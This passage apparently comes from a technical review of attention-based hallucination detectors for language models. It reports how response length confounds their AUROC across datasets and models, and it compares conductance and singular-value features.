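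The central theorem of Dahlem and colleagues is about direction rather than length. It states that detectors based on singular values, or on the spectrum of a symmetrised map, cannot distinguish a map from its transpose, in which every link points the other way. This matters little in a causal model, because the transpose would have tokens attending to later tokens, which the mask prevents.

### Results within length bins

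Agnimo and colleagues also divided the RAGTruth answers into fifths by length and tested the detectors within each group. Token count's AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 on average. The probability the model gave its own answer still had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group for Mistral-7B, but its AUROC fell to around chance or below for both Llama models. For Llama-2-13B, the attention score's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.77 across the groups. Length therefore does not explain every detector's performance, but a detector that still works among answers of similar length for one model may fail for another.

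Dahlem and colleagues went further by also removing the linear effect of length within each bin. They tested graph features, mainly conductance (how much attention crosses between parts of the graph) and the second singular value of the normalised map, which is high when conductance is low. They did not test LapEigvals or TOHA this way. In GPT-2, one such spectral feature had a correlation of 0.78 with length. Dividing it by √n changed the correlation to −0.61, so the usual kind of correction reversed the length effect instead of removing it.

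They attribute the correlation between estimated conductance and length to the estimation method, and say that exact conductance does not depend on length. Their own theorem contradicts this for some heads. When causal attention is spread evenly, they prove that every cut between earlier and later tokens has a conductance of at least 1/5 at any length. But if each token in a sequence of n tokens attends only to the nearest w tokens, a cut through the middle has a conductance of at most 2w/n. With a window of 10 tokens, this upper limit falls from 0.2 at 100 tokens to 0.02 at 1,000.

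Controlling for length removes only part of the signal on HaluEval. For Pythia-160M, it lowered the AUROC of a conductance feature by about 0.13, to 0.82. For the newer models tested, up to Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC after length control was between 0.66 and 0.79. These figures rest on a narrow range of lengths, because only a few percent of the shortest quarter of HaluEval responses are hallucinated, while about 99% of the longest quarter are. On TruthfulQA, where length predicts little, the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.57. The direction of each feature was also chosen using the labels, which pushes values near chance slightly above 0.5.

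The features that remained predictive after controlling for length differ in how much they add to simple attention statistics. Dahlem and colleagues compared each attention map with random maps in which every token received the same total attention as in the original. Relative to these random maps, the AUROC of conductance fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, while that of the second singular value stayed between 0.72 and 0.80. Conductance therefore mostly reflects which tokens receive attention, while the second singular value also depends on which tokens attend to them.

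They also ran a nested comparison that controlled for length, adding a measure of the map's asymmetry to conductance and the second singular value. AUROC improved significantly in 5 of the 15 model and data set combinations and fell significantly in one. The average gain was 0.012, and the largest was 0.089, for Pythia-160M on MedHallu.
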